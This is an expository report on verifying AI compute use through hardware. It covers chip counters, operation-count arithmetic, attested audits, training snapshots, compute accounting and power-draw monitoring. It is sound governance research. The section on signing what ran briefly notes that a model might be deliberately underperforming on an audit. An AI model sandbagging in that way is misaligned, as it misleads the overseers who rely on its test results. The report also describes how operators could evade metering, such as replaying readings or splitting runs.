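A regulator learns very little from a licence that runs down as the chip works, except that the owner has asked for another one. Usage reporting would give the regulator a count or description of the chip's work. Laws already depend on such counts. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up most AI computing. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators get these counts from the companies themselves.

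A chip could support three kinds of claim, each harder to prove than the one above it:

- It was busy for a certain time. This takes a trusted clock and a component that can tell work from idling.
- It performed a certain number of operations. This takes a trusted counter close to the arithmetic units.
- It ran a particular program on particular data. This takes a trusted component that sees the program, the model and the data, and signs hashes of them.

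Boot attestation alone can't support any of these claims, because it covers only the software a machine started with. A server that sat idle all October and one that trained a model all October could return the same measurements on 1 November. A usage report still needs boot attestation, because an owner who can replace the firmware can also replace whatever counts the usage.

### What a TPU counts, and who reads the counters

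TPUs measure a good deal about their own work. Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* lists a "duty cycle", the share of time the chip spent processing, and the utilisation of the TensorCore, which does most of the arithmetic. A debugging tool in the same library shows a fingerprint of the program on each core. Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026) describes a viewer that turns the chip's performance counters into utilisation percentages. These tools provide the raw data for the first two claims and some of the data for the third.

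According to Google's *Stop Training Blind*, the program that collects TensorCore utilisation readings from a TPU runs inside the customer's virtual machine and reads them over PCIe. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* explains how a customer can replace that program's settings. If the new settings omit Google Cloud as a destination, it stops receiving the readings. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on this program, although the design is reasonable for a tool that helps customers find slow code. It is unclear whether software in the virtual machine can also reset the hardware counters.

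AWS, AMD and Huawei also supply monitoring tools for their accelerators (Neuron Monitor, AMD SMI and npu-smi). Any reading that passes through the owner's software has the same weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that such software could invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. They conclude that research should focus on attested telemetry and tamper-resistant ways to read the counters. Ansari likewise rates existing counters as the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were built for debugging.

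The natural fix is for the chip's security processor to read the counters and sign the result. It is unclear whether the security processor in a TPU, Trainium, Instinct or Ascend chip can do this. The processor would need a connection to the counters as well as a signing key.

AWS's larger Trn2 instances might partly get around this with today's features. An AI company and a regulator could agree on a locked-down machine image that includes a metering program. The program would create a key pair, put the public key in the instance's attestation document and sign each reading with the private key. The regulator could then tell that the readings came from the agreed program, but it would still have to trust AWS about the hypervisor and the Trainium firmware.

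### From utilisation to 10²⁶ operations

A rough count of operations needs four numbers:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Take a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips. Tom's Hardware gives each chip a peak of 12.6 petaFLOPS, or 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, in FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. At 40% utilisation the pod performs

9,600 × 12.6 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

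It passes the EU's 10²⁵ in about 2.4 days and reaches 10²⁶ in about 24 days.

Developers often train in wider formats, such as 8-bit FP8 and 16-bit BF16, because four bits can give too little precision. On many accelerators, the peak rate halves each time the width doubles. The table assumes that the TPU 8t follows this pattern.

| Format | Assumed peak per chip (petaFLOPS) | Time to 10²⁶ at 40% utilisation | Operations in 24 days |
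|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 12.6 | 24 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8 | 6.3 | 48 days | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| BF16 | 3.15 | 96 days | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

A report that the pod was busy for 24 days therefore leaves the number of operations uncertain by a factor of four, even if the regulator knows the utilisation. Without the utilisation, the regulator can only safely use the upper limit of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which assumes FP4 at full speed. A rule also has to specify whether a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. If they count equally, a company that switches to the narrower format could reach the limit in a quarter of the time without getting a better model.

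To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. A hardware counter includes these repeats, but a developer's estimate based on the size of the model and its data usually doesn't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes duplicated operations among the problems that a system that accounts for computation has to handle.

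The TPU's own utilisation figure is based on samples. Google Cloud says the monitoring library samples the TensorCore for 10 microseconds in every second, or about 21 seconds over 24 days. Training repeats the same steps millions of times, so the average should be accurate if the owner is honest. It would be less reliable if an owner could predict when samples are taken and schedule work around them.

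### One run in several reports

An owner could also report the 24-day run as four separate six-day runs. Each would show 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below a limit of 10²⁶, and every count would be accurate.

To add the counts up correctly, the regulator has to know which ones belong to the same model. Each report could include a hash of the weights at the start and end of the run, so that the final hash of one run would match the first hash of the next. But the owner could alter a single weight between runs, which would change the hash completely.

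In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator produced from a short seed, so that the regulator can reproduce them. Weights that had already been trained would fail this check. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so an exception for it would have to require the developer to name the earlier run and add its operations to the new total.

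The owner might instead spread the work over several companies. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud company could divide its computing among others. A counter on a chip can't reveal this, so somebody has to combine the reports.

### Records that cloud companies already hold

Cloud companies have to count chip-hours to bill customers. According to Ansari, their records also cover accelerator type, network layout, power draw and network traffic, and regulators could already use these records. Google Cloud's monitoring shows how many TPUs are allocated to a virtual machine, how many are active and how heavily the customer is using them. Its audit logs record administrative actions.

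These records can also provide clues about the kind of work a chip did. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers were tested in cooperative settings, and a customer trying to disguise a training run would probably lower their accuracy.

| | Cloud company's records | Report signed by the chip |
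|---|---|---|
| Availability | In use for billing | Mostly a proposal |
| Who could falsify it | The cloud company | The vendor, or an owner who extracts the key |
| Number of operations | An estimate from hours and utilisation | A count, if a trusted component reads the counter |
| Program and data | Hints only | Possible, with a trusted execution environment |
| Chips in a customer's own building | Only if the cloud company runs them | Yes, if the owner passes the reports on |

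For rented TPUs and Trainium chips, the cloud company's records are good enough for many purposes. A tenant can interfere with a monitoring program in its virtual machine, but not with the company's record that the tenant rented 9,600 chips for 24 days. Chip-signed reports are more useful when Google or AWS trains its own models, because the company would otherwise be reporting on itself. They would also help with Instinct or Ascend chips that owners run themselves, because the owner has the only usage records.

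### Signing what ran

A trusted execution environment can sign evidence for the third claim, that a chip ran a particular program on particular data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for a developer who won't reveal a model's weights and an auditor who won't reveal the test questions:

1. The environment starts from a public image. The developer and the auditor check its attestation, then send it the model and the test in encrypted form.
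2. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test code from interfering with the rest of the system.
3. It signs hashes of the model, the test code, the test data and the result, together with the measurements of its own software, and publishes them in a public log.

A user can later ask for an attestation that an answer came from the model with that test result.

The prototype ran a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters in an AWS Nitro Enclave. These enclaves can't use an accelerator, so the model ran on a CPU, with its weights compressed to four bits each. The comparison below is with the uncompressed model on an ordinary Nvidia GPU.

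| | Enclave on a CPU | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in Schnabl and colleagues' summary is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave. They expect a GPU with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Even at 48 times the cost, a test of 500 questions is affordable, but serving a popular model is not.

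The signature proves that a model with this hash got this result on this test, but not that the test was good or that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The developer may also be running a second, untested model elsewhere. As with the hashes in Google's ledger for Private AI Compute, somebody still has to inspect the program that the hash identifies. Everyone also has to trust AWS, which signs the attestation.

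Customers who only send prompts to a cloud company's models can't get this kind of evidence yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor AWS's Bedrock offers attested inference through its ordinary interface. The paper estimates that companies could offer it within two to three years if a regulator required it, because the underlying hardware is already in production.

### Shavit's snapshots of a model in training

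An audit runs for minutes or hours, whereas training may occupy thousands of chips for months. Shavit's 2023 proposal therefore collects small samples during training and checks them afterwards:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory to the host. It keeps a hash of them on the chip, or signs the hash and sends it to a trusted server. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in false weights just beforehand.
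2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the whole model. The regulator receives only hashes of it.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights. On a small cluster that both sides trust, a program reruns some segments of the training and checks that the results roughly match.

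Inspectors need to visit surprisingly few chips. If a share x of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those has a chance y of holding an incriminating snapshot, the chance that s random inspections find at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − xy)ˢ

Suppose the company owns 100,000 chips and runs the pod of 9,600 in FP4 for 48 days, passing a limit of 10²⁶ operations after 24. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 91% of the pod's chips save at least one after the run passes the limit. Inspecting 26 randomly chosen chips from the company's 100,000 then gives a 90% chance of finding a chip with such a snapshot. A much smaller run is harder to find because it needs fewer chips.

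Shavit assumes an accelerator with attestation, rollback protection and signed firmware that can interrupt the chip's work and read its memory. For a chip that can't attest, Shavit proposes pairing it permanently with a host CPU that can. This might suit Trainium or the TPU 8tx, as long as the owner couldn't separate the chip from the CPU.

The checks on transcripts are the weakest part. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the method with false transcripts, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. One defence is to make developers commit to their training data before they know when snapshots will be taken. This seems hard to do in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data as it trains. The chip also has to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to do that.

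### Finding the reports that are missing

A developer could report honestly on permitted work and leave out the rest. Baker and colleagues discuss several ways to prevent this when chips themselves sign records of how they produced a model or an output, which they call workload certificates. A chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has signed, so a regulator that had received 411 when the count was 412 would know one was missing. The chip could also slow down unless the regulator confirms receipt, in which case the confirmation would act as a kind of licence to run at full speed.

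Another option is "compute accounting", which compares the chip-hours covered by certificates with the total the chips had available. The pod of 9,600 chips has about 6.9 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner says the chips ran continuously but the certificates cover only 6.2 million chip-hours, 0.7 million are unexplained. At the FP4 rate above, that is enough time for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU threshold. Small gaps add up across this many chips, so the owner also needs to keep good records of repairs and idle time.

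*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) uses the same method to prove that a developer has not done something, such as train a model above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators keep a register of workloads for this purpose. Both depend on a complete list of chips, because accounting for every hour on known chips does not show what ran in a hidden data centre.

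Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification because they don't want to rely on the chips alone. The layers are security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors for physical signs such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, and that the layers are stronger together. On-chip features would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues doubt that those in the current and next generations of chips are robust. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so chips with a flaw that firmware can't fix might stay in use for years. Taps and sensors could be added to existing machines, but nobody has worked out how to tell from the tapped data whether a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

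### Experiments in 2026

Searches of recent preprints found no 2026 demonstration of signed metering or workload evidence on a TPU, Trainium, Instinct or Ascend chip. Some of the new work might still apply to these chips because it doesn't require security features on the accelerator.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for checking that a company fine-tuned or ran a model as it promised. The accelerators do the work unprotected and leave cryptographic evidence of each block of computation. A trusted environment on a CPU later recomputes a sample of the blocks. AFTUNE is designed this way because support for trusted environments on accelerators "remains inconsistent". *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides the work similarly for training that protects personal data. The CPU keeps the model and checks samples of an untrusted GPU's calculations. Either approach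 could in principle suit a Trainium server. But CPUs are slow, so they can check only a small part of a large run, and the checks don't show what else the accelerators did.

Two other experiments measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of AI and non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a GPU was doing only the idling and inference its operator had declared. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

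The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 9,600 chips would raise about 26,000 false alarms a day, so a regulator would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson found that the monitor can fail silently if the operator runs training while the monitor is learning what permitted work looks like.

A probe doesn't need a key, signed firmware or the vendor's help, which makes it attractive for Cerebras and Groq machines as well as Ascend. But other accelerators may draw power quite differently, and each would need new recordings. The regulator would also need physical access to the building and a way to protect the probe from tampering.

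### Hiding a workload and still reporting on it

Confidential computing removes some of this evidence, including the performance counters on Nvidia's GPUs. Encryption between chips also makes a network tap much less useful. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could disclose some keys to chips under its own supervision, or leave confidential computing off during normal operation. Many tenants would dislike both options.

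The operator can still see how many chips a hidden job uses, for how long, and how much electricity they draw. The operator can therefore still make the first claim and give an upper limit for the second.

A trusted execution environment can also reveal a chosen fact while hiding everything else. Suppose an AI company trains a model on rented accelerators and wants to hide the model from both the cloud company and the regulator. All three agree on a public checking program, which runs inside the protected environment alongside the training job. The program adds up the operations and signs a statement that the total stayed below 10²⁶. The regulator verifies the attestation and learns nothing else about the run. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the program's output to a few bits, because a longer output could leak the model.

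The checking program has to inspect the actual work, not just accept a total from the training software. One place it could do this is where Huawei's GuardAIn prototype compares a job's actual task list with an approved one. The tenant must also be unable to run a second job without the program. A cloud company could prevent this by renting out confidential accelerators only for approved machine images that include the program.

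Nobody can impose that condition on a company that owns its machines and runs them itself. The company could install the checking program on half of them and not report the rest, so the regulator would need compute accounting as well. The regulator would also have to trust the owner not to attack its own meter, because a trusted environment depends on its host for physical security, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).
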